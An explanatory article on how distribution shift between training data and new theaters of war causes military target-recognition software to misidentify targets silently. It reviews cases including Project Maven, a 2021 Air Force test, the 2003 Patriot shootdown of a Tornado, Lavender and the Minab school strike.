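# Distribution shift between training data and new theaters of war as a source of wrongful targeting

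## What distribution shift is and how it leads to a wrongful strike

Automatic target recognition software finds and classifies possible military targets in sensor data, such as drone video, infrared images or aircraft radar images. Most current versions use a neural network trained on thousands of labeled images. Those images show particular vehicles and people in particular places and seasons, through particular sensors. A force may then use the software in another theater, a region and conflict with its own terrain, weather, population and enemy. Distribution shift is the difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data it processes in use. When the shift is large, the software tends to make more mistakes, and some of them can lead to an attack on people who are not lawful targets.

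The rule of distinction, part of the law of armed conflict, requires each side to distinguish civilians and civilian objects from combatants and military objectives, and to attack only the latter. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Wrongful targeting means attacking a person or object that is not a lawful target, including those on one's own side. Blanchard and Bruun, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, list misidentifying people and objects among the humanitarian consequences of bias in military AI. Bruun and Bo (2025) argue in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* that such bias may affect compliance with distinction, with proportionality (the ban on excessive civilian harm) and above all with the duty to take precautions before attacking. Bias in their sense is broader than distribution shift, but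 both include unrepresentative training data.

Distribution shift includes cases where an enemy repaints trucks or takes over civilian ones, since that changes what any model will see. It does not include two related problems. An attacker can calculate a slight change to an image's pixels that makes one particular model misread it, even though the theater has not changed. The software can also recognize a building correctly when the people who put it on the target list were wrong about its use.

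### From a sensor image to a labeled box

*Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology* (Ratches, 2011) divides the processing into stages. Pre-processing removes noise, steadies the picture and corrects dead pixels. Detection separates possible targets from clutter, the military word for everything else in the scene. Classification sorts the possible targets into broad groups, such as armored vehicles, transports and privately owned vehicles, and later stages try to identify the specific type.

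The operator usually sees a box around part of the image, a label and a confidence score. A typical classifier computes a number for each class it was trained to recognize and converts these numbers into positive fractions that add up to one. The class with the largest fraction becomes the label, and that fraction becomes the score. The system hides candidates that score below a threshold someone has set, such as 0.8.

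Recognition software can contribute to a strike more or less directly. In a decision aid, it marks objects for an analyst, and people do the rest. Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for analyzing drone video, began that way. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only those targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Recognition software may still find, track and rank potential targets, time the shot or steer the munition at the end of its flight. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". That category includes operator-supervised weapons, where a person can step in and stop an engagement. The directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons, so a stand-alone decision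 aid appears to fall outside it even if its output is used in a strike.

Many existing weapons fit more than one of these categories, depending on the mode in which they run. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* gives the example of a system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds. International forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The American definitions may also change, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 tasks the Pentagon with rewriting the directive, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

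### What the network learns besides the target

Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its labels match the known ones as often as possible. This procedure does not separate the vehicle from its surroundings. If the ground around one type of vehicle differs consistently from the ground around another, the network can learn to use the ground to tell them apart.

An experiment with synthetic aperture radar shows how well a network can identify vehicles from the background alone. This radar forms images by combining echoes collected along a flight path, and it works at night and through cloud. For more than 25 years researchers have tested recognition software on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, and modern networks score about 99 percent on it. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the central square of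 every image, including the vehicle, and left only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these empty frames identified the right vehicle 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for random guessing.

Shaya traces the general finding to work from 2004 and 2005, which showed that several recognition methods scored well by exploiting ground that the training and test images shared. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) attributes the false link to similar ground texture, and similar contrast between vehicle and ground, within each class. In an earlier study that Shaya cites, a network given only the vehicles' shadows reached 77 percent accuracy. The vehicle does cast the shadow, but the shadow's length changes with how steeply the radar points down.

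None of this lowers the score while the ground stays the same. Shaya therefore turned to ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection of images of 40 civilian vehicle types in five kinds of scene. The network trained on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil. It was right 96.8 percent of the time on held-back images from those scenes, but only 22.8 percent of the time on factory, urban and woodland scenes. Hiding the background raised accuracy on the new scenes to 30.8 percent, so the background had caused some of the errors there, but most of the loss remained.

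SARATR-X, a network first trained on about 180,000 radar images, did no better. It relied on the background more than a network first trained on ordinary photographs, and its accuracy on the new scenes was 16.8 percent. Viewing angle had its own large effect. With the amount of training data held constant, accuracy averaged 57 percent when the radar's downward viewing angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. Networks trained at a single angle scored between 83 and 89 percent at that angle.

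These numbers should be applied to war only with care. The task was to tell 40 civilian models apart, and mistaking one truck for another is a lesser mistake than mistaking a truck for a missile launcher. The 96.8 percent is probably also too high, because radar images of one vehicle from neighboring directions are nearly identical. The size of the fall is therefore specific to this test, though two decades of similar results also show a fall.

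### Covariate, label and concept shift

Statisticians describe the situation with a joint distribution. Let x stand for an image and y for its correct label. The expression p(x, y) gives the probability of meeting that image together with that label. Distribution shift then means

p_train(x, y) ≠ p_deploy(x, y),

where the left side describes the training data and the right side the new theater. The joint distribution can be split in two ways, p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y), and the kinds of shift differ in which factor moves. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, define three.

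In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the probability of each label given an input, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, snow changes how a tank looks in an image, but the correct label is still "tank". A new camera, a lower flight path or a move from day to night also changes the images without changing the correct labels. A model that had learned the correct label for every possible image would be unaffected. Real models learn only from the images they are given, and often rely on shortcuts such as the soil around a vehicle, so they can mislabel unfamiliar images.

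In label shift, the proportions of the classes, p(y), change while the appearance of each class, p(x|y), stays the same. Hodge and colleagues illustrate it with a class that was absent from training, but the term more commonly refers to familiar classes in new proportions, with a new class as the extreme case. For example, a military force encounters label shift when it moves from an armored front to a busy civilian road. Suppose a classifier flags 95 percent of military vehicles and mistakenly flags 5 percent of civilian ones. Among 1,000 vehicles, half of them military, it flags 475 military vehicles and 25 civilian ones, so 95 percent of its flags are correct. On a road where only 20 of 1,000 vehicles are military, it flags 19 military vehicles and 49 civilian ones, so only 28 percent of its flags are correct, even though its error rate for each kind of vehicle is unchanged.

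Concept shift changes p(y|x), the probability of a label given an image, while p(x), the distribution of images, stays the same. When fighters start using civilian pickup trucks, an image that used to show a civilian vehicle may now show a military one. The reverse happens when villagers drive home in abandoned army trucks. Better image quality doesn't help, because the trucks look the same as before and only their users have changed. Relabeling all pickups as military would make the software more dangerous to civilians who drive them.

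A new theater will usually bring several kinds of shift at once. A snowy theater also has different roads and traffic, and the enemy adapts to both. Distinguishing the kinds is still useful because detecting each one requires different evidence. New unlabeled images can show that the scenery has changed, but they cannot by themselves show that pickups now carry fighters.

Shift can also occur within the conditions that developers planned for. Hodge and colleagues distinguish the conditions a system is meant to handle from the smaller region its training data covers, and note that a model may have failed to learn parts even of that region. In their example of a car built for Europe, a Chinese road sign is outside the planned conditions, while a rare European sign is within them but appears in too few training images. Similarly, a specification may list "winter" when the winter training data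 came from only a few days of light frost.

### Why the failure can be silent

A silent failure is a rise in errors that neither the system's confidence scores nor its interface reveals. It can happen when a model loses its calibration, the match between its confidence scores and how often it is right. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 90 percent of the labels with a score of 0.9 are correct. Developers check and adjust calibration on images whose contents they know, but those images nearly always come from the same collection as the training data, so the adjustment is not guaranteed to hold for images from another collection.

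In the traffic example, suppose a vehicle scores 0.95 where half of all vehicles are military. If the score is correctly calibrated, the odds that the vehicle is military are 19 to 1. On the civilian road, the starting odds are 1 to 49 instead of 1 to 1, so the odds for this vehicle drop to 19 to 49, a probability of about 28 percent. The screen still shows 0.95, because the network computes the score from the image alone and the image is the same.

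Errors from covariate shift can also go unnoticed because a classifier whose fractions must add up to one has no "none of these" option, so it gives an unfamiliar object the name of a familiar one. Shaya tested a version of this with a network trained on images of 30 vehicle types at the test radar angle and images of ten other types only at an angle 45 degrees away. The network correctly identified only 9 percent of the images of those ten types, compared with 22.4 percent when it had no training images of any type at the test angle. Adding images of some types had made it worse at recognizing the others. It assigned 89.5 percent of the images of the ten types to one of the 30 types it had seen at that angle. But it identified those 30 correctly 69 percent of the time, so an operator who checked it on them would have found it reasonably competent.

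Shaya calls these misidentifications confident, but the experiment counted labels and did not report confidence scores. It shows that the network assigns labels from its training to unfamiliar inputs. The failure is silent when those wrong labels also get high scores, as happened in a US Air Force test of a targeting program. An ordinary classifier has no built-in warning for unfamiliar inputs, though separate detection methods can sometimes provide one.

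Combat also makes the problem hard to detect. Developers find errors by comparing labels with the truth, but a unit at war seldom learns what it actually struck. The vehicle may have been behind enemy lines or burned beyond recognition. If nobody reaches the site, a destroyed tractor can stay in the records as a destroyed launcher, which raises the system's apparent accuracy. In *Known Unknowns*, a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, Holland Michel (2021) applies the title phrase to such system failures because people can be sure that some will occur when field data differ from development data, but cannot say in advance which.

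### From a wrong label to a strike

Most wrong labels harm no civilians. If the software mistakes one model of enemy tank for another, the tank is still a lawful target, and a tank it misses altogether is not attacked. The dangerous errors are labeling a protected person or object as a target and failing to detect civilians near a real target.

A recognizer trained on desert images and used over snow-covered farmland might label a tractor with a long trailer as a rocket launcher, with a score above the threshold. The analyst who sees the labeled image on a screen is the first person who can catch the error, and often the best placed to do so, because the analyst still has the image. Some errors are easy for anyone watching to see. In October 2020, a sensor company's executive demonstrated an algorithm for telling military from civilian vehicles, and the video marked a man walking in a parking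 lot and a tree as identical targets, according to Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*.

A tractor under snow is harder for the analyst to recognize. Conditions that confuse the network, such as distance, glare or an odd angle, also make the picture less clear to the analyst, and radar images look little like photographs in any conditions. The analyst also sees the label along with the picture, and so is checking a suggestion rather than judging the image independently. Popular Science distinguishes errors that turned up in testing from those that did not. Soldiers who know that a camera mistakes trees for people will watch for that error. If an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of warm radiators for a group of people, and no test ever revealed that error, they may have no reason to doubt the sensor until the shooting is over. Most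 errors in a new theater are ones that testing has not revealed, because nobody has tested there.

Next the analyst, or someone later in the process, looks for corroboration, such as a second sensor, an intercepted message, or an hour of watching who walks up to the vehicle. An independent source provides a strong check, but confirmation from the same model on the next frame of video, or from another model trained on similar images, is weak because it can repeat the first mistake for the same reason.

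A commander then decides whether to attack, and may see only a line of text giving a launcher's coordinates, without the image, the score, or any note that the software has never worked over snow. The commander can still ask what the report is based on and weigh the expected harm to civilians, but that estimate of harm may also depend on software that is unreliable in the new conditions. Holland Michel described to Popular Science a hypothetical reconnaissance drone that wrongly rates an area as very unlikely to contain civilians. Soldiers acting on the rating would not necessarily know it was faulty, and might have no time to check. The example doesn't show how often reviewers miss such errors, but this kind is particularly hard to catch because the screen shows no box around the missed civilians for anyone to question.

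After launch, there are even fewer chances to catch the error. Some munitions use their own recognition software to find the target near the end of their flight, and that software can also misidentify objects in the new theater. An operator may be able to call off the strike, but only if the link to the weapon holds and something looks wrong in the seconds available.

An autonomous weapon attacks without an analyst checking the individual target or a commander deciding whether to strike it. If an operator supervises the weapon, that person can still break off the attack, but has to notice the error unprompted and in time. Without supervision, nobody examines the tractor. The last human judgment about whether the software can tell it from a launcher comes before activation, when a commander decides to use the weapon in that place and season.

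## Documented failures of military systems outside their training conditions

The tractor mistaken for a launcher is an invented case, and so is the best-known story on the subject, in which an army trains a neural network to spot tanks and finds out too late that it has learned to tell cloudy photographs from sunny ones. The essayist Gwern traced versions of the story back decades and concluded that it is an urban legend. The research that seems to have inspired it used training images assembled in a way that ruled out the mistake. There are fewer real cases, and most are reported in less detail than the legend.

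### The Air Force test of 2021

In 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program, as reported in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first received data from a sensor that viewed the ground at a slant and searched for a single surface-to-surface missile. It then received data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost straight overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time". He worried more that its confidence was 90 percent, and he blamed the choice of training data rather than the algorithm.

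This is a silent failure, as defined earlier. If most of the scores were near 0.9, a screen set to hide labels scoring below 0.8 would still have shown the operator nearly all of the wrong ones, with no sign that they were wrong.

The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test can't show which of them lowered the program's accuracy. Shaya's radar experiments make the angle a plausible cause, but they used a different kind of task. Simpson also didn't give the number of images, the exact score for the original conditions or a breakdown of the errors. The missing breakdown makes it hard to judge the danger to civilians, because "25 percent accurate" could describe a program that merely overlooks three missiles out of four or one that labels fuel trucks as missiles, which could get their drivers killed.

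Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, told Defense One that this kind of brittleness comes from training on too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. A self-driving car company can send out more cars to photograph pedestrians, but armed forces often have a lot of one type of imagery, such as overhead video, and very little of anything else. They also can't easily photograph a Russian or Chinese missile from every side.

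Nobody fired at anything in Simpson's test, but later retellings have made this unclear. In a 2026 article about the war in Iran, Air Force Times wrote that the program had scored about 25 percent "in real conditions", which a reader could easily take to mean combat. The case is good evidence that a military recognizer can be both badly wrong and highly confident, but it rests on one officer's spoken summary and doesn't show how often this happens.

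### Project Maven's first deployment

The Pentagon began using Project Maven's software in a live operation in December 2017, eight months after setting up the program. The software searched video from ScanEagle, a small drone, for people, cars and types of building. According to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists*, the software identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time a few days into the trial. The team revised the algorithm six times in about eight days, and accuracy rose to around 80 percent.

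The developers had trained the software on thousands of hours of archived drone video from the Middle East. Allen (2017) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that people had labeled more than 150,000 images by hand. The team hoped to have a million labeled images by the end of January 2018, because the software had to cope with many altitudes, viewing angles and image resolutions. The place where the team first used it still looked different from those in the archived video. Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, said it had more scrub, fewer buildings and animals that had not appeared in some of the training videos. He therefore thought it essential to refine the algorithm during the first five days of any real deployment.

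Shanahan openly described distribution shift in a system already in use. He gave no score for the software on Middle Eastern footage it had not seen in training, so nobody can tell how much of the 40 percent error came from the new surroundings and how much from the eight-month-old software itself. The improvement suggests that adjusting to local conditions helped, although the updates may also have fixed unrelated faults.

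A 2026 book on Maven by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson gives a less favorable account. In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (2026), Manson writes that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project day to day, pushed minimally tested systems into live wars because he believed nothing else would improve them. She places the first deployment in Somalia, whereas Government Executive reported an undisclosed location in the Middle East. If she is right, the software had moved to another continent, which would fit Shanahan's remarks about the landscape. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), Manson told her interviewer, Hendrix, that the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would cause less of a stir.

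Maven's first algorithms judged each frame of video separately, so the boxes around objects flickered on and off. They also marked far too much, and the analysts soon stopped using them. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the book, Kraus (2026) adds that the operators disconnected the software. More than half of its detections were still wrong after a Maven contractor helped them find uses for it. Allen had reported strong praise from users in the month of the deployment.

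Software can be both "80 percent accurate" and "wrong more than half the time" because the two figures may measure different things. Suppose a video contains 100 objects. The software labels 80 correctly, misses 20, and also draws boxes around 100 rocks and bushes. It has identified 80 percent of the objects, yet 100 of its 180 boxes are wrong. Someone deciding whether to trust a box needs to know how many of the boxes are wrong, and the Pentagon's early account of Maven left that figure out.

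The software also had successes. During a live American raid, it detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book, describes a shepherd who walked into view just before a planned drone strike. An analyst took 40 seconds to notice him. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it found him in less than a second. A generally unreliable recognizer may still catch a civilian whom a tired analyst would miss, so anyone estimating the harm it causes has to weigh such cases against its false detections.

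### Desert, jungle and snow

In Afghanistan in 2018, Maven's algorithms labeled trees as people and rocks as buildings, but they improved. *Point, click, destroy* reports a success rate of 70 percent there and 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson described the same drop to The Wire China, with accuracy of 30 percent or lower, and said that the objects were different as well as the background.

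This is the closest the public record comes to a direct comparison of one military system in two theaters. The evidence is weaker because no one has published how many images the testers used, which objects they counted, or whether they scored both places the same way. Still, the drop is too large to attribute to rounding, and it is consistent with academic results on vehicles photographed against new backgrounds.

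The most widely repeated figures come from Bloomberg's reporting in early 2024, and they have changed as they were repeated. The host of Bloomberg's podcast *Inside Project Maven, the US Military's Mysterious AI Project* (2024) says that people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identify a tank about 84 percent of the time, and Maven closer to 60 percent. Experts told Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson that Maven's figure could fall as low as 30 percent when the image contained snow or cloud, or when the software was searching for a new type of object.

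*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, refers to training data that came mostly from deserts and to lower success in other environments, but does not mention snow. Air Force Times reports that accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility, and describes the 60 percent figure as a score for objects in general. Manson explained on the podcast that much American military imagery comes from the Middle East, and that performance suffers in a place like Ukraine, with its snow, cloud and rain. The accounts are therefore more compatible than they first appear, since most of the training images came from deserts and snow was one of the conditions in which the software did badly.

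The podcast gives no human score for snow or cloud. Snow also makes tanks harder for people to recognize, and no training set would let a model detect a tank completely hidden by cloud. Some of the fall from 60 to 30 percent may therefore come from poorer images rather than a lack of similar training data. To separate the two causes, testers would have to show the same images to human analysts and to a model trained on similar weather.

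After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, American forces began using Maven to find Russian equipment and pass its location to the Ukrainians. The algorithms couldn't recognize objects in snow, Manson told The Wire China, and detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent. They also couldn't tell a working tank from one whose turret had been blown off, so the Americans couldn't use them to judge whether a strike had succeeded. The military collected more satellite images, including pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had its suppliers retrain the models. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses how officers called companies such as Microsoft and Amazon for better algorithms overnight. Detection scores then began to rise.

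New training data would not have helped much if the images had simply been too poor. Since retraining raised the scores, the images must have contained enough information to recognize at least some of the tanks, and the earlier models had not learned to use it. But Manson gave no final score, and the weather changed over the same months, so the size of retraining's effect is unknown.

By May 2022 the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently sending Ukraine what it called "points of interest", a phrase that avoided the word "target". Kraus reports 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. *Point, click, destroy* reports that the military started with more than 1,500 algorithms in 2021 and 2022 and kept about two dozen for Ukraine. Long after the system arrived there, it was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometer, or 1,000 in an area ten kilometers on each side. People evidently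 removed most of these before passing anything on, but neither review gives the share of the points sent to Ukraine that were wrong.

The most recent work concerns the sea around Taiwan. In 2023 the Pentagon began a large effort to collect pictures of Chinese ships, and its developers have since shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that can recognize a Chinese destroyer. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy was still lower than anyone would want, despite the enormous amount of data. On a drone boat with a single camera, a drop of spray on the lens could interrupt the tracking.

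### The Patriot battery and the British Tornado

The most thoroughly investigated case is the destruction of a Royal Air Force Tornado by an American Patriot missile at 2:48 a.m. on March 23, 2003, as the aircraft was returning to its base in Kuwait. It involved no neural network. Both crew members, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, died. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, the Patriot battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, and fired in self-defense.

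The Patriot's computer classified approaching objects using rules written by engineers. It compared each object's flight profile and other features with the criteria for a hostile missile, and checked whether the object replied to a radio signal used to identify friendly aircraft. The British board of inquiry found that the criteria were very broad because engineers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the board thought they should have been "much tauter, based on the known threat from Iraq". The Tornado met the criteria when it began its descent toward the airfield, and its identification equipment was not working, so no reply identified it as friendly. The aircraft was about a minute's flying time from the battery, and neither crew member had time to eject.

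The mismatch resembles label shift. Broad criteria are easier to defend where many real missiles are coming in, since missing one can do great harm. In 2003, most of what flew over Iraq and Kuwait was friendly. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that any aircraft in that sky was almost by definition American or British. False alarms could then outnumber real warnings, as on the civilian road in the earlier example.

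The way crews operated the Patriot was also suited to a different kind of war. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software, which suited heavy missile attacks (quoted in MIT Technology Review). The batteries also had little or no contact with the radar planes that were tracking friendly aircraft and could, in theory, have told the crews to hold fire.

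The two governments emphasized different causes. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Caplin (2004), a British junior defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003* lists eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, crew training and the routing of aircraft.

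An official inquiry found that the Patriot's classification criteria, which did not fit the theater, were one of several causes of the deaths of two allied airmen. The case is an example of wrongful targeting, though the victims were not civilians. It is of little use for understanding how neural networks fail. Investigators could read the Patriot's criteria and see that they were too broad, but nobody can read a network's criteria that way because they are spread over millions of numbers.

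### Lavender and the definition of a fighter

Membership in an armed group is much harder to define and check than the type of a vehicle. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to rate people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that the program had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war, and that officers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

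A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and had included civil defense workers in the training data. Lavender learned partly from patterns of communication. If some of its examples of militants were civil defense workers, it would tend to give high ratings to other people with similar phone use. The army then applied it to the general population, where civilians vastly outnumbered fighters.

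Abraham's sources said the army checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 percent were correct. If the checkers used the same loose definition as the trainers, they would have counted a civil defense worker as a correct identification, and the real error rate would have been higher than 10 percent.

The army disputes the description, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and army directives. The two accounts conflict on what the software does and how officers used it, and no outsider has been able to examine the system.

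Even if Abraham's sources are right, the main fault they describe is bad labeling, which would have caused errors without any change of theater. Distribution shift arose when Lavender, trained on a selected group of known cases, was applied to a whole population at war. His report does not measure the two effects separately, so Lavender is at most suggestive evidence about shift.

### The school in Minab

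On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. At least 168 people died, more than 100 of them children under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials cited by Air Force Times. The American military was using Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that grew out of Project Maven, and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Members of Congress asked whether the software had picked the school as a target.

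The published reports suggest that the target record was out of date. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Revolutionary Guards, and it had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. People briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had produced the coordinates from outdated intelligence, which did not show that the building had become a school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarizes a later Los Angeles Times report about an aging target database and a missed note that the site was a school.

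A better image classifier would not necessarily have helped, because even if it had correctly recognized the building as a building, the database would still have listed it as part of a base. Checking the database against newer sources, such as the school's own website, can correct a stale record, whereas distribution shift usually requires new training images or a decision not to rely on the software in that place.

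The reports leave open the possibility that AI contributed to the attack. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek article of November 2026, describes press reports in which US officials blamed ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI as well as outdated intelligence. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Software that speeds up target selection can leave people less time to notice an outdated entry, even if it never misreads an image. None of the reports attributes the strike to a classifier that failed in unfamiliar conditions.

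### Why nobody has traced a civilian death to distribution shift

No government, court or news organization appears to have publicly traced a civilian death to distribution shift in a targeting system. The accuracy figures show that recognition software has performed badly in new theaters, and the Tornado inquiry shows that ill-fitting classification criteria can contribute to deaths. It is reasonable to infer that poor recognition in new theaters also contributes to civilian deaths. The lack of a proven case is weak evidence of how rare such deaths are, because proof would require evidence that armed forces rarely collect and almost never publish.

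To attribute a targeting mistake to distribution shift, an investigator would first need the image, the label and score the model gave it, and the exact version of the model. Bloomberg counted more than fifty rounds of improvement to Maven Smart System in its first ten months of supporting Ukraine, so the version in use on a given day may soon have been replaced. The investigator would then have to compare the image with the training data and show that the same model, or one trained on local images, classifies similar scenes correctly in familiar conditions. Otherwise, the model might have made the same mistake anywhere.

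Outsiders can do none of this. Maven has been exempt from reporters' freedom of information requests for years, and Kraus notes that its budget is classified. Manson told The Wire China that the companies that supply the algorithms do not learn precisely how the military uses them either. She told Hendrix that Maven could in principle make strikes easier to investigate because it tags every piece of data, but those records stay with the military.

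Human approval can also hide the software's role in a mistaken strike. In most of these systems, a person accepts or rejects the software's suggestion and a commander orders the attack, so an inquiry can truthfully record a human misidentification and look no further. According to Kraus, one officer described agreeing with Maven's conclusions in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." If one of those suggestions had been wrong, the official cause might well have been the officer's failure to check it. However, a mistaken strike by a force that has recognition software does not prove that the software was involved. An American drone strike in Kabul in 2021 killed ten civilians, and Maven played no part in it.

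The Tornado inquiry had advantages that inquiries into civilian deaths usually lack. Both governments knew at once which aircraft had been lost and which battery had fired, and the dead men belonged to an allied air force that convened its own board. When American strikes kill civilians, the military itself does much of the investigating. Air Force Times reported in 2026 that Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties had recently shrunk from ten people to one.

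## Comparing the new theater with the training data

Some of the mismatches in these cases were predictable. Planners in 2003 knew that many allied aircraft would be flying over Kuwait, and Ukraine's snowy winters are well known. Anyone deciding whether to use recognition software in a new theater should therefore start by listing how the theater differs from the training data. This requires information about the theater and a record of which sensors took the training images, at what angles, where, and in which months. A force that bought its software from a supplier may have trouble getting that record.

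### What to list, and what a force can know before it arrives

Engineers use the term "operating conditions" for the settings in which recognition takes place. *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, by Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross of the US Air Force's laboratory, sorts them into conditions of the target, the sensor and the environment. That scheme suits a test range, but in a populated country the list also needs entries for civilian objects and the people who live there.

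A force knows most about its own sensor and viewing angle, because it chooses them. It can know the radar or camera model and the planned flight height months ahead, although air defenses or low cloud may later make crews fly higher or lower. Maps and satellite images show the terrain, and the calendar gives the season. The weather on a particular day is less certain. Planners can know that January usually brings snow, but not whether the first week will bring powder, slush or fog, each of which changes the images differently.

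Intelligence services usually know which types of tank and launcher the enemy owns. They know less about how crews have modified them, for example by bolting on armor or welding cages over the turret to protect against drones. Vehicle registers and street photographs can show which tractors, buses and logging trucks are used in the new theater. This research costs far less than collecting radar images, but it is easy to skip if no one is assigned to study civilian vehicles.

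The dress and habits of the population are the hardest to know from a distance. A system that looks for armed people or suspicious movement may be trained on data from a place where few civilians carry guns, then used where hunters carry rifles in the woods every winter. Residents and aid workers can describe such habits, but war changes them. Families flee in convoys, travel at night to avoid shelling, and gather firewood in groups once the heating fails. The radar and satellite experiments described below covered vehicles and buildings but not people, so they don't measure how much differences in dress and habits reduce accuracy.

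### MSTAR and its misleading scores

Most of the controlled evidence on the other differences comes from radar, and for decades it came from the MSTAR dataset. The American military collected these images near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995 and at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in November 1996. According to Wise and colleagues, 11 of the 23 individual objects in the public release are T-72 tanks. Some of the tanks carry fuel barrels or reactive armor, which is made of explosive blocks.

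Researchers train a network on 3,671 images taken at a downward angle of 17 degrees and test it on 3,203 taken at 15 degrees, a setup they call standard operating conditions. The same individual vehicles appear in both sets. Extended operating conditions involve larger changes, such as a much steeper angle, a turned turret, extra equipment or partial cover. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996), in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, wrote that these conditions were designed to reflect real battlefields. They also warned that methods relying on measured example images can handle only the situations in those examples. The MSTAR program was instead developing software that predicts how a target would look in a situation it has no images of. The warning applies to today's neural networks because they learn from examples.

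Scores on the MSTAR dataset under standard conditions rose between 2001 and 2025. In *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) list two methods from 2001 that scored 90 and 97 percent and one from 2025 that scored 99.95 percent. They conclude that MSTAR is close to saturation and that high scores often reflect tuning to the dataset rather than practical performance.

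One cause, described in the first section, is the ground around the vehicles. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) cites an experiment in which a trained classifier's accuracy fell from 98 to 33 percent when researchers removed the ground from the images. Hiding the vehicle instead lowered it to 27 percent, so the ground mattered almost as much as the target. A study that Shaya cites comes closer to simulating a move to a new theater. When researchers replaced the ground in the test images with other ground, accuracy fell to between 50 and 60 percent. Reliance on the background is also hard to train away. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, researchers varied the background's contrast with the vehicle, but large networks still relied too much on the background because its texture remained.

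MSTAR's test images are also public, so researchers can adjust a method until its score on them improves, as Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf point out in their survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020). A unit at war can't adjust its method on its future targets beforehand. The high scores also don't cover less ideal conditions such as foliage, according to *Foliage penetration study using adapted SAR algorithm for munitions* (2021).

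Finally, the vehicle sits in the middle of nearly every image. Furukawa (2017), in *Deep Learning for Target Classification from SAR Imagery*, trained a network on centered images and then shifted the test images. Accuracy fell from 98.75 percent with no shift to under 90 percent with a shift of three pixels, less than a meter on the ground. When Furukawa trained the network on randomly shifted images as well, accuracy at the same shift was about 98 percent. Developers who know about this weakness can therefore fix it easily.

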